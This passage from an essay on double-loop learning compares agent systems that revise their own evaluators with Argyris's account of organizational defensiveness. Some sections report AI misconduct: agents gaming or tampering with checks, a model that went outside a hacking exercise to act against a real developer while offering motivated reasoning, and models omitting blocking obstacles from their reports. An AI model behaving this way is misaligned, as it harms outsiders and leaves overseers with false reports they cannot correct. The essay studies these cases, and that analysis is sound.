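*b = I_ε⁻¹(1 + S, 1 + F)*

Here *S* and *F* are the numbers of anchor papers the reviewer got right and wrong. *I_ε⁻¹* gives the *ε*-quantile of a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each accuracy is given those results. Iacob and colleagues set *ε* at 0.05, so the reviewer's accuracy exceeds *b* with 95% probability. Suppose three reviewers reach a checkpoint.

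| Reviewer | Right | Wrong | Raw accuracy | Score *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current evaluator | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0.619 |
| Challenger A | 78 | 22 | 78% | 0.704 |
| Challenger B | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.636 |

Challenger A takes over. Challenger B has a higher raw accuracy, but ten papers are weak evidence.

The system then has to re-rank the writers. Suppose the old evaluator accepted 36 of 40 papers by one writer, Ana, and 30 of 40 by another, Ben. The new evaluator judges 40 fresh papers from each and accepts 10 of Ana's and 18 of Ben's. The system erases the old scores, so Ben now leads by 45% to 25%. If it had added the new results to the old ones, he would lead by only 60% to 57.5%, and the new standard would have little effect on the search. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, the ranking barely changed after a replacement, and the system eventually stopped replacing evaluators.

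They also prove a limit on how much a replacement can cost:

*Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η*

*Q* is a reviewer's accuracy on the whole anchor, and *η* is the largest error in any candidate's score. The possible loss is greatest when the old reviewer's score is too low by *η* and the new one's is too high by *η*. If *η* is 0.05, a reviewer that is right about 70% of the anchor could be replaced by one that is right about 60%. The possible loss shrinks as results accumulate. If the system knew every reviewer's exact accuracy, each new reviewer would be right about at least one more paper than the one it replaced, so an anchor of 100 papers would allow at most 100 replacements. The theorem guarantees progress only towards agreement with the anchor.

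### Code, papers and proofs

The main comparison was with a search that also used hyperagents but kept its evaluators fixed. In programming, both searches could use executable tests, and the Red Queen system added a code reviewer as a second evaluator. Its best coder passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, compared with 75.0% for the fixed-evaluator search and 68.8% for the same model with an ordinary agent program.

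There were only 28 held-out tasks, and the two searches scored 23 and 21 on them. At high reasoning effort they scored 24 and 23, and on the 166 Polyglot exercises they scored 119 and 116. The Red Queen search also used more tokens to find its best DeepSWE coder, 587 million against 429 million.

The code reviewer's record makes it doubtful that better judging produced even this gain. The system replaced the reviewer 11 times, but the best coder appeared after the third replacement. Every reviewer except the last accepted more than 80% of patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts gave the search almost no information. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of passing ones. The earlier reviewers may have helped in another way, such as by giving the coder comments to consider when revising a patch.

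Paper writing is a better test of the idea, because no benchmark can score a new paper directly. The writer starts from a title and an abstract. Iacob and colleagues had each resulting writer produce 100 papers, then submitted them to four automated reviewers. The table shows how many each reviewer accepted.

| Reviewer | Writer from fixed-evaluator search | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer from the company Sakana AI | 1% | 5% |
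| Reviewer from Hyperagents | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 86% |
| Red Queen reviewer | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

Finding the best Red Queen writer took about five times as much searching. Another Red Queen writer, found with a roughly equal search budget, averaged 38.8%, so most of the advantage did not come from the larger budget. The advantage also did not come from a judge biased in its favor, since the averages without the Red Queen reviewer are 25.7% and 43.7%.

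It is less clear that the papers were better as science. No human expert read them, and the four reviewers disagreed so much that the average scores depend heavily on which reviewers were on the panel. In the initial design, the writer was a single call to a language model and could not run experiments. A panel that reads only the finished paper can judge how convincing it is but cannot tell whether the research was actually done.

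The best evidence for replacing the reviewer comes from a smaller experiment with a weaker model. When the reviewer stayed fixed, the writer learned to satisfy it so well that it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer help the search choose between writers. With replacement, the search continued to find differences between writers, and the reviewer's accuracy on the anchor was 91%, compared with 78% for the fixed reviewer. An additional mechanism, described below, raised it to 95%.

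For mathematical proofs, the anchor was a set of human-graded solutions to olympiad problems. The Red Queen search found a more accurate grader than the fixed-evaluator search did, at a third of the cost. In a later comparison using another model, however, the full system's grader matched the human grade on 67.3% of 548 solutions, while the grader from a fixed-evaluator version matched it on 65.7%. That difference is well within the margin of error.

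The prover, the agent that writes proofs, attempted 20 problems, and three automated graders marked its work out of 7. It averaged 4.33, compared with 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator search and 4.07 for a pipeline designed by people, with standard errors of about 0.4. Without the Red Queen grader's marks, the prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed pipeline 4.08.

The best Red Queen prover seems to have come to write the kind of proof that the Red Queen grader favors. For each of the other provers, all three graders gave full marks to the same number of proofs. But the Red Queen grader gave full marks to 12 of the best Red Queen prover's proofs, while the two outside graders gave them to eight and nine. The Red Queen grader had learned to give credit for tersely written proofs. It may have been right to do so, or the prover may have learned to leave out steps that any other grader would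 require. Human mathematicians would have to mark the proofs to settle the question.

Iacob and colleagues also tried a changing evaluation in the robot-training task from Hyperagents. Some searches scored every design on walking. Others began with walking, added an obstacle with sides half a metre wide after about 20 evaluations, and widened the sides to a metre after about 50. The searches with obstacles did better at making the robot jump, a task that no design had practised. A changing standard can evidently help a search, but the researchers wrote the schedule in advance, and the agents had no part in revising it.

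### A reviewer as hard on machines as on people

The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 45% of human-written papers but between 64% and 86% of those written by AI. The anchor could not reveal this bias, because it contains only papers by people. Iacob and colleagues therefore gave the Red Queen system an adversarial pool. Whenever it replaces a reviewer, the AI papers that the old reviewer accepted go into the pool, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. The score becomes

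*Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4*

where *p₊* and *p₋* are the reviewer's accuracy on papers that conferences accepted and rejected, and *r* is the share of the pool it rejects. The system uses a cautious estimate of each, as before. A simple example shows how the pool can change the winner.

| Reviewer | *p₊* | *p₋* | *r* | Accuracy on anchor | Score with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 80% | 20% | 85% | 0.70 |
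| Strict | 70% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 0.80 |

In the experiment, reviewers of both kinds appeared early in the search, and the pool determined which line won. The winning line's instructions included "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone." Its reviewer accepted 32% of human papers, and 29% and 31% of the papers by the two Red Queen writers. Iacob and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is equally strict with AI and human work.

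Equal acceptance rates show equal strictness only if the papers are equally good, and nobody measured their quality independently. The same reviewer accepted 10% of the papers by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search, so its match with the human rate depends on which writer's papers it reviews.

The new reviewer was also stricter with human-written papers. Its accuracy on held-out human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for an earlier Red Queen reviewer. The published rates imply that it accepted 31 of the 50 papers that conferences had accepted, down from 38, and one of the 50 they had rejected, down from four. A journal worried about receiving too many generated papers might accept that tradeoff, but an author whose good paper was rejected might not. Appealing to the formula would not settle the disagreement, because the researchers chose its weights.

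### Whose standard changed?

A new reviewer changes what counts as success for the writer. The clearest example is the proof grader, which began with four possible labels and no rubric. One edit added an instruction to be strict about unproved steps, and a later one added an instruction to credit correct proofs that differ from the reference solution or cite standard results briefly. After the later edit, some proofs that had counted as failures were counted as successes.

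A new standard can be more lenient than the one it replaces. In the Polyglot runs, successive code reviewers narrowed the reasons for rejecting a patch until they could reject one only for a defect visible in the patch itself.

The system does fairly well on three of the four questions about a revised goal. It can change its evaluators, although a challenger must win a comparison before it takes over. Evidence against the old evaluator prompts the change, namely that it disagreed with people's judgments more often than the challenger did. The replacement also affects later behaviour, since the archive then promotes different writers. The writing agent does not examine the standard, but this matters little if the whole system is the learner. In a firm, the people who question a norm are often not the ones who work under it.

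The second loop does not extend to the standard for accepting a new reviewer. A reviewer is selected for agreeing with the anchor, a set of past human decisions, and the researchers supplied both the anchor and the rule for using it. If a reviewer concluded that conferences had undervalued careful replications and began accepting them, its accuracy against the anchor would fall and it would not be selected. Revising the writer's goal is double-loop learning for the writer, but the system as a whole is still doing single-loop learning because agreement with past human decisions remains its fixed criterion. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a good anchor confines evaluators to the judgments it contains, and that a biased one lets them drift.

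The anchor has a second weakness in work that has no benchmark. It measures how well a reviewer judges papers written by people, but the search relies on the reviewer's judgment of papers written by agents. In programming, Iacob and colleagues could check whether skill on the anchor carried over to judging agents' work, because tests showed which patches worked. Over the first three replacements, the reviewer's anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.22, but it still accepted nearly everything the coders produced. Only the last reviewer, which scored 0.48, could tell some good patches from bad ones. Paper writing has no such tests, so a reviewer's anchor score could rise for a long time without the reviewer becoming a better guide for the writers.

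### Judging without an anchor

Some systems use no outside judgments once they are running. In a 2024 method called Self-Rewarding Language Models, a model scores its own answers, trains on those scores and repeats the process. A successor, Meta-Rewarding, also has the model compare its own judgments and trains it to judge better. Errors can compound under this kind of training. Model judges tend to favour long answers and text like their own, so a model trained on its own judgments may produce more of both, and the retrained model then judges the next round.

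Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, tested what an anchor adds. Their evaluator combines small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of defect. An evolutionary search adds, changes and retires detectors so that the combination agrees with an anchor of only ten items and fits the consensus about unlabelled outputs. A second search uses the evaluator to improve the agents' skills, which are reusable instructions for doing a task.

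Across programming, database queries and report writing, this system achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same skill search achieved with correct answers or the best available rubric. When Zhang and colleagues removed the anchor-based safeguards, the evaluator collapsed into an uninformative detector. Removing the process for retiring detectors did not cause this collapse. In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude from this experiment that better skills do not prove the evaluator valid. An agent can improve for some other reason while its evaluator deteriorates, much as the DeepSWE coder improved under reviewers that accepted almost everything.

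Other results show that a system can work without labels for a while. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) updates a task-solving agent and its grader in alternate rounds. The grader learns from the solver's work and from its own reports, without correct answers. Updating one at a time makes it easier to see what each change did. On four benchmarks, the solver did better than two earlier methods, even when those methods used the benchmark's own evaluator. The standard version uses a separate set of labelled tasks to determine when to stop and which versions to keep, but Gao and colleagues report similar performance without it, using a fixed number of rounds.

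The system in *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels and starts afresh on every task. One agent attempts the task, and an evaluator inspects the result with tools, for example by opening a spreadsheet and recalculating the totals. The system may then propose new instructions for the evaluator. The old and new evaluators both inspect the same outputs, and a fixed reviewing model compares their reports twice, with the order reversed the second time. The new evaluator replaces the old one only if the reviewing model prefers its report both times.

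In one case, the agents overlooked a way to retrieve a contact list. The evaluator found the method, and the system added an instruction to fetch the list. It also added a check on any future claim that a resource is unavailable.

On 600 office tasks, this method passed 37.0%, compared with 35.4% when the evaluator's instructions stayed fixed. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, but two other sets of tasks showed a difference in the same direction. Lin and colleagues also adapted the Red Queen system to work without its anchor, the part that keeps its evaluators accurate. This version passed 33.7%, which is weak evidence of how the original would perform. A search with access to the benchmark's scores passed 42.6%, so outside feedback still helped more than a better evaluator.

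These successes do not rule out drift. Lin and colleagues ran only three rounds per task, so errors had little time to accumulate. They also point out that the agent, the evaluator and the reviewing model may make the same mistakes. Comparing two evaluators cannot catch an error that both make. In one task, the evaluator wrongly treated a file's date as the date of a business transaction, and the system selected a wrong answer.

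*Verify by Doing* also keeps the requirements of each task fixed. A better evaluator checks them more thoroughly, so replacing the evaluator changes how success is measured but not the goal. The goal also stays fixed in Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), *When the Critic Falls Behind*, whose system continually rewrites a list of criteria for diagnosing an agent's weaknesses. A criterion becomes dormant when its problem disappears and active again if the problem returns. The system averaged 53.7% on unseen tasks, compared with 49.2% for the best competing method. The criteria guide its search for improvements, but it chooses which improvements to keep by their performance on a separate set of tasks. A system can therefore rewrite its evaluation criteria in every round and still be doing single-loop learning.

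Systems whose evaluators evolve still commonly rely on an outside check. *VeriEvolve* (2026) compares several such systems and finds that each validates its evaluators against a benchmark, a formal proof checker, labelled examples or human judgment. One of them lets agents rewrite their own benchmark of mathematical problems but keeps the proof checker Lean fixed. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) describes an image-editing system that adjusts its evaluator to match human scores before using it to train the editor.

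### Agents that choose their own objectives

An evaluator can also be wrong because it leaves something out. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system for scientific problems where this happens often. Its inner loop searches for the best candidates, such as molecules, under the current objectives. In the outer loop, one agent analyses the results, another proposes new objectives, and a third turns them into scoring functions. Scientists can help analyse results and propose objectives, comment only on the analysis, or leave everything to the agents.

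In one project, scientists asked for new antibiotics against *E. coli* that were potent, harmless to human cells and unlike existing drugs. A version of SAGA with fixed objectives found molecules with high predicted potency, but many were poor drug candidates. When the full system ran without human help, its analysing agent found that the most potent molecules tended to look least like drugs, and that many contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planning agent then added objectives for metabolic stability and resemblance to known drugs, and the next molecules scored better on the scientists' own final tests.

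Du and colleagues made 28 of SAGA's molecules in the laboratory. Four stopped at least 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a substance that makes the bacterium's outer membrane easier to penetrate. Only one of the four worked without much harm to human cells, and it needed a fairly high dose. These results are a respectable start for drug discovery, but they are weaker evidence for changing the objectives, because the comparison with the fixed-objective version relies on computed scores.

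SAGA's revision of goals fits Simon's chain of means and ends. The inner loop treats metabolic stability as an end, but it is a means to the useful antibiotic that the scientists wanted from the start. The agents cannot decide that the world needs a cheaper way of making an old antibiotic more than it needs a new one. Within those limits, SAGA can add a consideration that nobody had listed, whereas the Red Queen system can only improve its agreement with judgments that people have already made. But SAGA has nothing that would show at once whether a new objective was a good idea, so it depends on the final evaluation or the laboratory to find out.

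### Correcting a criterion and gaming it

An agent that can change its evaluator can correct a flawed test, but it can also get around one that works. In a case reported in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, an agent raised its score by interfering with a check instead of fixing the fault the check was meant to detect.

Suppose a team of agents writes research reports, and its evaluator passes any report that cites at least five sources. The agents have begun to pad their reports with irrelevant sources. Readers have labelled 50 older reports as useful or not useful, and these serve as the anchor. Two agents each propose a new evaluator.

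| Evaluator | Agreement with readers | New reports that pass |
|---|---|---|
| At least five sources (current) | 31 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| At least three sources | 27 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Every source supports a claim in the report | 43 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

If the team adopts whichever evaluator passes most of its work, it will choose the three-source rule and learn nothing about its reports. If it chooses by agreement with the readers' labels, it will choose the rule about supporting claims and have to write better reports. The lower pass rate does not by itself show that the new rule is accurate, because an evaluator that failed every report would have an even lower one. The evidence for the new rule is its agreement with labels that the team did not produce.

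This works only if the agents cannot tailor an evaluator to the answers. The Red Queen system therefore uses one set of examples to teach its meta agents and another to decide which designs succeed, and it never shows the meta agents the results on the second set. Zhang and colleagues similarly audit their evaluator against a second anchor that the search never reads.

Gaming can also show that a criterion needs correcting. In Zhang and colleagues' report-writing task, the skills evolved to exploit the rubric. An independent judge caught this, and adding one detector repaired the evaluator. Another judge, which was given the task's requirements, then favored the evolved reports over the original ones in 77% of pairs, excluding ties. The agents exposed the rubric's weakness by exploiting it rather than by disagreeing with it, and the correction depended on a check outside their control.

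An anchor offers no such protection against faults that its examples do not contain. If none of the 50 labelled reports cites an invented source, an evaluator that ignores invented sources scores no worse for it. An agent might notice the problem and propose an evaluator that checks for it, but the new evaluator would only tie with the old one, and under the Red Queen rule the old one stays. The team would keep passing reports with invented sources until someone added a labelled example of the fault.

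## Why organizations avoid questioning their goals, and whether AI agents do too

If none of a team's labelled reports contain invented sources, the team has no evidence that its evaluator ignores invented sources. In human organizations, someone often has the evidence. A salesperson knows that a target is driving customers away, but the target stays in place because she keeps quiet or her manager doesn't pass the message on. Argyris thought this was predictable, because people at work protect themselves and one another from embarrassment, and the errors that are most awkward to mention are often the ones that would call a policy into question.

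### Model I and Model II

Argyris and Schön found that nearly everyone they studied had much the same theory-in-use, meaning the rules that a person's behaviour actually follows. They called it Model I and proposed Model II as a replacement. The next table condenses the comparison of the two models in *Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational contexts* (Auqui and Furlan, 2023), a review of 128 studies.

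| | Model I | Model II |
|---|---|---|
| What the person tries to secure | Sole control, winning, rationality, and no show of negative feelings | Valid information, free and informed choice, and responsibility for carrying out the choice and monitoring it |
| How the person acts | Controls the task alone and decides alone how to protect others | Shares control of the task and of how people protect one another |
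| How colleagues respond | They become defensive and take few risks | They are less defensive and take more risks |
| What happens to ideas | People seldom test them in public | People test them in public |
| What the organization can learn | Single-loop lessons | Single-loop and double-loop lessons |

Suppose a manager must talk to an older officer whose work has slipped. Under Model I, she privately decides that he has lost interest, uses friendly questions to lead him to the same conclusion, and takes his irritation as confirmation. He never gets to tell her that he has been covering for two absent colleagues. Under Model II, she would tell him which work worried her and what she had concluded from it, then ask what she had missed. She might still be right, but he would have a chance to correct her if she was wrong.

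Argyris and Schön reported that most people endorse Model II but act according to Model I. People notice this inconsistency more easily in their colleagues than in themselves, so they see little reason to change. The theory is also hard to test, because if almost everyone follows Model I, there are very few Model II organizations for comparison. This makes it difficult to show that Model I prevents double-loop learning.

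### How information changes on its way up

Argyris's explanation starts with the limits of human attention. A foreman can see how his machine runs and knows why output fell on a given day. A director responsible for 40 machines can't follow each one that closely, so she relies on totals and steps in when a figure falls outside its permitted range. The totals leave out most of the circumstances behind the results.

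This is a sensible way to manage, but it means the director will sometimes blame people for things they couldn't help. In Argyris's account, employees protect themselves by withholding information, doctoring it, or caring less about the work. The director then has worse information, so she asks for more detailed reports and a system that is harder to tamper with. Her staff take this as distrust. They become more fearful and more careful about what they report, which makes her information worse still. Argyris mentions recorded cases in which employees saw an information system producing errors and let them through while the costs mounted.

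Small losses at each level of management can add up to a badly distorted picture. Suppose a company's staff notice 100 routine faults and 100 signs that a policy is wrong, and their reports pass through three levels of management to reach the board. Each level passes on 95% of the routine faults it hears of, but only 70% of the signs that the policy is wrong, which are more awkward to raise. The board hears of about 86 of the faults and 34 of the signs. The policy therefore looks much sounder to the board than it is, even though no single manager has hidden very much.

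Argyris's theory also predicts which errors an organization will correct. The organization can correct errors that people know about and can admit at little risk, and errors that would be more dangerous to hide than to reveal. It tends not to correct errors whose discovery would expose how people have been hiding things, or whose correction would violate its norms. For example, staff can usually report a late delivery easily, but it is much harder to report a sales target that they can reach only by misleading customers, because anyone who reports it has to admit to doing so.

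Argyris used the term "defensive routines" for policies and practices that spare people embarrassment or threat and, in doing so, prevent them from learning. These routines can outlast the people who started them, because newcomers learn what not to mention. People also hide that they are hiding something. One sign of this is the "just in case" file, which employees keep ready in case a superior asks.

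Model II is meant to break the cycle at the point where people decide what to report. If the director shows the foreman her figures and explains what she infers from them, he can correct the inference without accusing her of anything, and has less reason to doctor next month's numbers. But she still can't watch 40 machines, and Argyris didn't think the limits of attention would ever go away. He also cited research suggesting that people who had accepted the new behaviour and learned it well still couldn't use it in everyday life. He ended his article without practical recommendations because, as far as he knew, nobody had done the research to support any.

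### The newspaper

Argyris's example is a large newspaper whose top managers treated one another as rivals. Most of them insisted that the rivalry would fade once the paper had a clear organizational structure and a tighter financial information system. Argyris doubted this, but he helped them get technical advice.

A year later, some errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones remained, hidden inside the new financial system. Suppose, for example, that the editor and the advertising manager used to argue openly about who should give up pages. Now each has a budget, and the editor pads her forecast in September so she has something to give up in December. The finance department sees a forecasting error and asks her for better forecasts.

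The managers who had most strongly resisted discussing their rivalry admitted that the new system had not reduced it, and that the rivalry was now harder to deal with because it had become tied to the system. This is the best evidence in the case, since they were conceding a point to an adviser they had overruled. But Argyris predicted the failure, advised the company and reported the result himself, and he had no second newspaper for comparison that had dealt with the rivalry first.

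The new system made single-loop learning easier by giving managers a better way to compare results with plans, but it could not record that the managers were trying to defeat one another. Argyris saw a similar problem in quality control, where companies set up small units to check everyone else's work. These units soon have quality problems of their own, and they try to correct them by the same methods.

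### Facit

A company can also miss evidence against its goals by looking in the wrong place. In *Organizations as Action Generators*, Starbuck (1983) describes how this happened at Facit, a Swedish maker of business machines. Facit sold typewriters, desks and other products, but its top managers thought of it as a maker of mechanical calculators. In the mid-1960s it borrowed heavily to build new plants, and soon made better mechanical calculators at lower cost than any other company. Sales and profits more than doubled between 1962 and 1970.

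Facit had excellent results on the measures it cared about, with low costs, fast service and few breakdowns. Its top managers concluded that the market would move slowly to electronic calculators because they relied on information about their existing customers, who liked mechanical ones. Facit had no procedure for gathering information from people already buying electronic calculators. Some of its engineers and junior managers knew very well what was happening, but their knowledge did not reach the top managers.

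When demand for mechanical calculators collapsed, Facit's managers closed the typewriter and office furniture factories to try to save the calculator factories. After two years of losses, the board sold the company. The new managers discovered that demand for typewriters was at least three times what Facit could produce, and demand for furniture at least twice. The sales staff had been turning orders away. Facit recovered in less than a year and added electronic products that a subsidiary had designed earlier but the old managers had declined to make.

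Because the company already had the products and customers, its fast recovery suggests that the old managers' view of it was a large part of the problem. But the buyer may also have brought money and contacts, so we can't tell from this case how much difference the new view made by itself.

Starbuck's explanation depends much less on embarrassment than Argyris's does. He thought that organizations act mostly out of routine, and that people work out the reasons afterwards. A factory makes calculators because its owners built it to make calculators, and its managers then describe whatever happens as a reason to continue. Facit's managers classified electronic calculators as one more "competitive threat" and responded as usual, by making mechanical calculators more cheaply. The engineers' silence may have been a defensive routine, but a company could make the same mistake with frank engineers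 if nobody's job included asking them about electronics.

### Do interventions work?

Argyris and Schön believed that people could learn Model II with help. In a typical programme, researchers observe and interview participants to infer their theories-in-use, and show them the results. Participants then write out a difficult conversation in one column and what they were thinking in another, which makes their defensive habits visible. They then practise new ways of acting until these become routine.

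Auqui and Furlan concluded that such interventions are seldom effective. Their search left out everything Argyris and Schön wrote themselves, so this is a verdict on how other people have fared. The following results come from studies in their review:

- Hardless and colleagues (2005) used role-play and shared problem-solving to get staff to rethink how they managed projects. The effect on later practice was very limited.
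- Vashdi and colleagues (2007) adapted the Israeli Air Force's debriefing sessions for surgical teams. The teams did learn, but most of what they learned was single-loop.
- Mazur and colleagues (2012) classified 504 instances in which employees tried to improve their work, and counted only 26 as double-loop behaviour.
- Stavropoulou and colleagues (2015) reviewed 35 papers on systems for reporting incidents in hospitals. In 33 of them, the evidence showed only single-loop learning.
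- Witherspoon (2014) found that coaching leaders to reflect on their own thinking helped them see difficult situations differently and act differently in them.

Measurement is an even bigger problem. Of the 45 studies that mainly tried to measure double-loop learning, 24 relied on questionnaires alone and eight on interviews alone. Another eight used reports or other text, half of them together with interviews. Only five included any observation of what people did. A questionnaire records only people's espoused theory, so a manager may tick "we regularly question our assumptions" even if nobody in the office does.

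Studies define double-loop learning in different ways. Of 24 studies that were mainly about the concept, 14 required a change in both thinking and behaviour, as Argyris and Schön did. Eight required only a change in thinking, and two only a change in behaviour.

Poor measurement probably doesn't explain the disappointing results. Questionnaires should exaggerate double-loop learning, since people tend to describe themselves favourably. Three of the interventions relied mainly on observation, and two of these, the project management exercise and the surgical debriefings, produced little double-loop learning. Auqui and Furlan suggest that interventions fail because they neglect the setting, and that they may need 18 to 24 months and commitment from senior people. This is plausible, but it is based on a handful of studies and nobody has tested it properly.

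The evidence therefore supports Argyris's claim that double-loop learning is rare and hard to bring about. It gives less support to his explanation that defensive routines are the main obstacle. When a programme tries to remove these routines and fails, they may have been too strong, or the main obstacle may have been something else.

### What an agent says and what it does

AI agents make one part of Argyris's theory easier to test. A researcher can't return an executive to the same moment 25 times, but can do this fairly easily with an agent, asking what it thinks in some runs and asking it to carry on in others.

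The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, did this after an incident in July 2026. It was testing how well AI models could complete hacking exercises. In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and acted against a real, uninvolved software developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

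Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation without internet access. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the harmful act and added as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the situation.

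With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would be harmful and outside the limits of the exercise. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it still continued in every one of the 25 runs. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to act against the developer, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where, when asked, they said that continuing would harm a real person. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

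When Mythos 5 claimed that the developer was simulated, it often gave bad reasons. For example, it inferred that the developer was a program because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, though many human developers use such tools. It also argued that the person couldn't be an outsider because a properly designed exercise would never involve one, which assumes that the model's plan was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured continuing. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model they tested, including less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning".

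The longer Mythos 5 worked on the task, the more often it answered that the developer was simulated, although the evidence for this had not improved. This resembles what Starbuck saw in organizations, where people decide on an action and then construct a problem that justifies it. In the original run, the summary also called real people "personas", so anything that relied on it, including the same model a few steps later, started from a false description. An agent can therefore distort a report even when it reports only to itself.

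Part of the gap may arise because a direct question draws attention to possible harm, while a long technical task may not. In the runs where models carried on, they explicitly considered real-world harm only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. In many of these runs, the models seem to have overlooked the question of harm rather than tried to avoid the answer. Oversight alone can't explain the results for Mythos 5, because its bad reasons would then have pointed in both directions.

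In a broader set of 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 attempted the most serious kind of unsanctioned act in 60% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. Newer Anthropic models did better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, so it is unclear how much it has improved. All of these experiments involved hacking exercises, which may not resemble ordinary office work.

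In Argyris and Schön's terms, the espoused theory was that an agent should not harm outsiders, and the theory-in-use was to finish the task. This is good evidence that an agent's espoused theory and theory-in-use can conflict. It is weaker evidence that agents avoid questioning their goals, because the model could have kept its goal and looked for a permitted way to reach it.

### Obstacles that don't reach the report

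A finding that OpenAI published in November 2026 comes closer to the problem Argyris described. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses such omissions in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

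Most obstacles, such as a missing file, call only for single-loop learning because someone can fix them without changing the goal. But some are evidence that a goal should change. Suppose a support agent can't answer a complicated question honestly within the ten-minute limit, so it sends a help page and reports the ticket as closed. If this happens with 60 of every 1,000 tickets and none of the reports mention it, an improvement procedure based on those reports won't reveal any reason to question the limit.

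An AI collective has an advantage over a firm in that it can log problems automatically. When an agent tries to open a missing file, the program that runs it can record the failure, even if the agent never mentions it. A firm has no such record of everything a foreman notices. An improvement procedure that reads the logs can therefore find many obstacles that the agents didn't report.

Logs are less useful when the obstacle is a matter of judgment, because a judgment like "ten minutes is too short" doesn't produce an error message. The agent's written reasoning might contain that judgment, but it can also mislead a monitor, much as a doctored report can mislead a director. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an earlier incident in which Anthropic's automatic monitor would probably not have flagged a model's conduct, because the model's faulty reasoning made the conduct look acceptable.

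### Defensiveness without embarrassment

One could object that this has little to do with Argyris's theory, which is about people who fear looking foolish or losing an argument. An agent has no reputation to protect and will probably not remember the conversation. Its failure to report bad news may be more like a jammed fuel gauge than a defensive reaction. If the cause is different, the remedies may be too, and there would be little point in teaching an agent Model II.

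Training could produce the same behaviour even without the feeling. Developers train models partly by rewarding work that passes tests or pleases the people who rate it. If a report that ends "task complete" tends to score higher than one that ends "I couldn't finish because the file was missing", training will favour models that don't mention the missing file. Similarly, Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model, and they describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

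Compliance with authority could also produce the pattern. This may be what happened in the laptop experiment, when the writer hedged its claims under a manager's orders. An agent ordered to finish a task may act as if it isn't supposed to mention obstacles.

Information may also go unreported because nobody asked for it. Facit missed information about electronic calculators because no procedure collected it. An agent might not mention a missing file simply because its instructions require a summary of what it did, but not of what it failed to do.

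The effect of OpenAI's added instructions is the most striking difference from Argyris's account. If companies could remove defensive routines by telling people to report problems, they would have done so long ago. Mythos 5 also mostly stopped when explicitly told to, after 16 pieces of evidence had failed to stop it. These results count against a deep-seated need for self-protection. But they don't settle which of the other explanations is right, because an agent that complies with authority will also report obstacles when an authority tells it to.

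### How to tell the explanations apart

A researcher could give an agent the same blocked task many times and change one thing at a time. Each explanation predicts that a different change will reduce the omissions most.

| Explanation | Change that should help most |
|---|---|
| The agent protects itself | Someone else's mistake, instead of the agent's own, caused the obstacle |
| Training rewarded work that looked finished | Developers retrain a copy of the model and give full credit for accurate reports of failure |
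| The agent complies with authority | A colleague with no authority assigns the task and reads the report |
| Nobody asked | The report form includes a blank space for obstacles |

Suppose the agent fails to mention a missing file in 60 of 200 runs, and the number stays close to 60 when someone else deleted the file, when a colleague reads the report and when the form has a space for obstacles, but falls to 15 in the retrained copy. That would be good evidence for the explanation from training. If the number fell under one of the other conditions instead, the result might be harder to interpret. Training may have taught the agent to comply with authority. Models also learn from human writing, which includes many examples of people covering up their mistakes, so an agent might hide its own mistakes more often than other people's without feeling anything. The experiment could still show that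 an agent behaves as though it had something to protect, which would help a developer decide what to change.

The obstacles should vary too. Argyris's theory predicts that people will report a broken machine more readily than a bad policy. A researcher could block half the runs with a missing file and the other half with a flaw in the goal, such as a time limit that rules out honest answers, and make both equally easy to notice. An agent that omitted both kinds of obstacle equally often would have a general problem with reporting. If it mentioned the missing file in 190 of 200 runs but the bad time limit in only 140 of 200, its omissions would fit the selective pattern Argyris described, whatever their cause.

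## Who should be able to change a collective's goals

Suppose a support agent reports that the ten-minute limit rules out an honest answer. Someone then has to decide whether to keep the limit. The agents have read the tickets, so they may know best what is wrong with it, but they would also be setting the standard their own work has to meet. The people who set the limit don't have that conflict of interest, but they may not have read a ticket in months.

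### Why a goal may need to change

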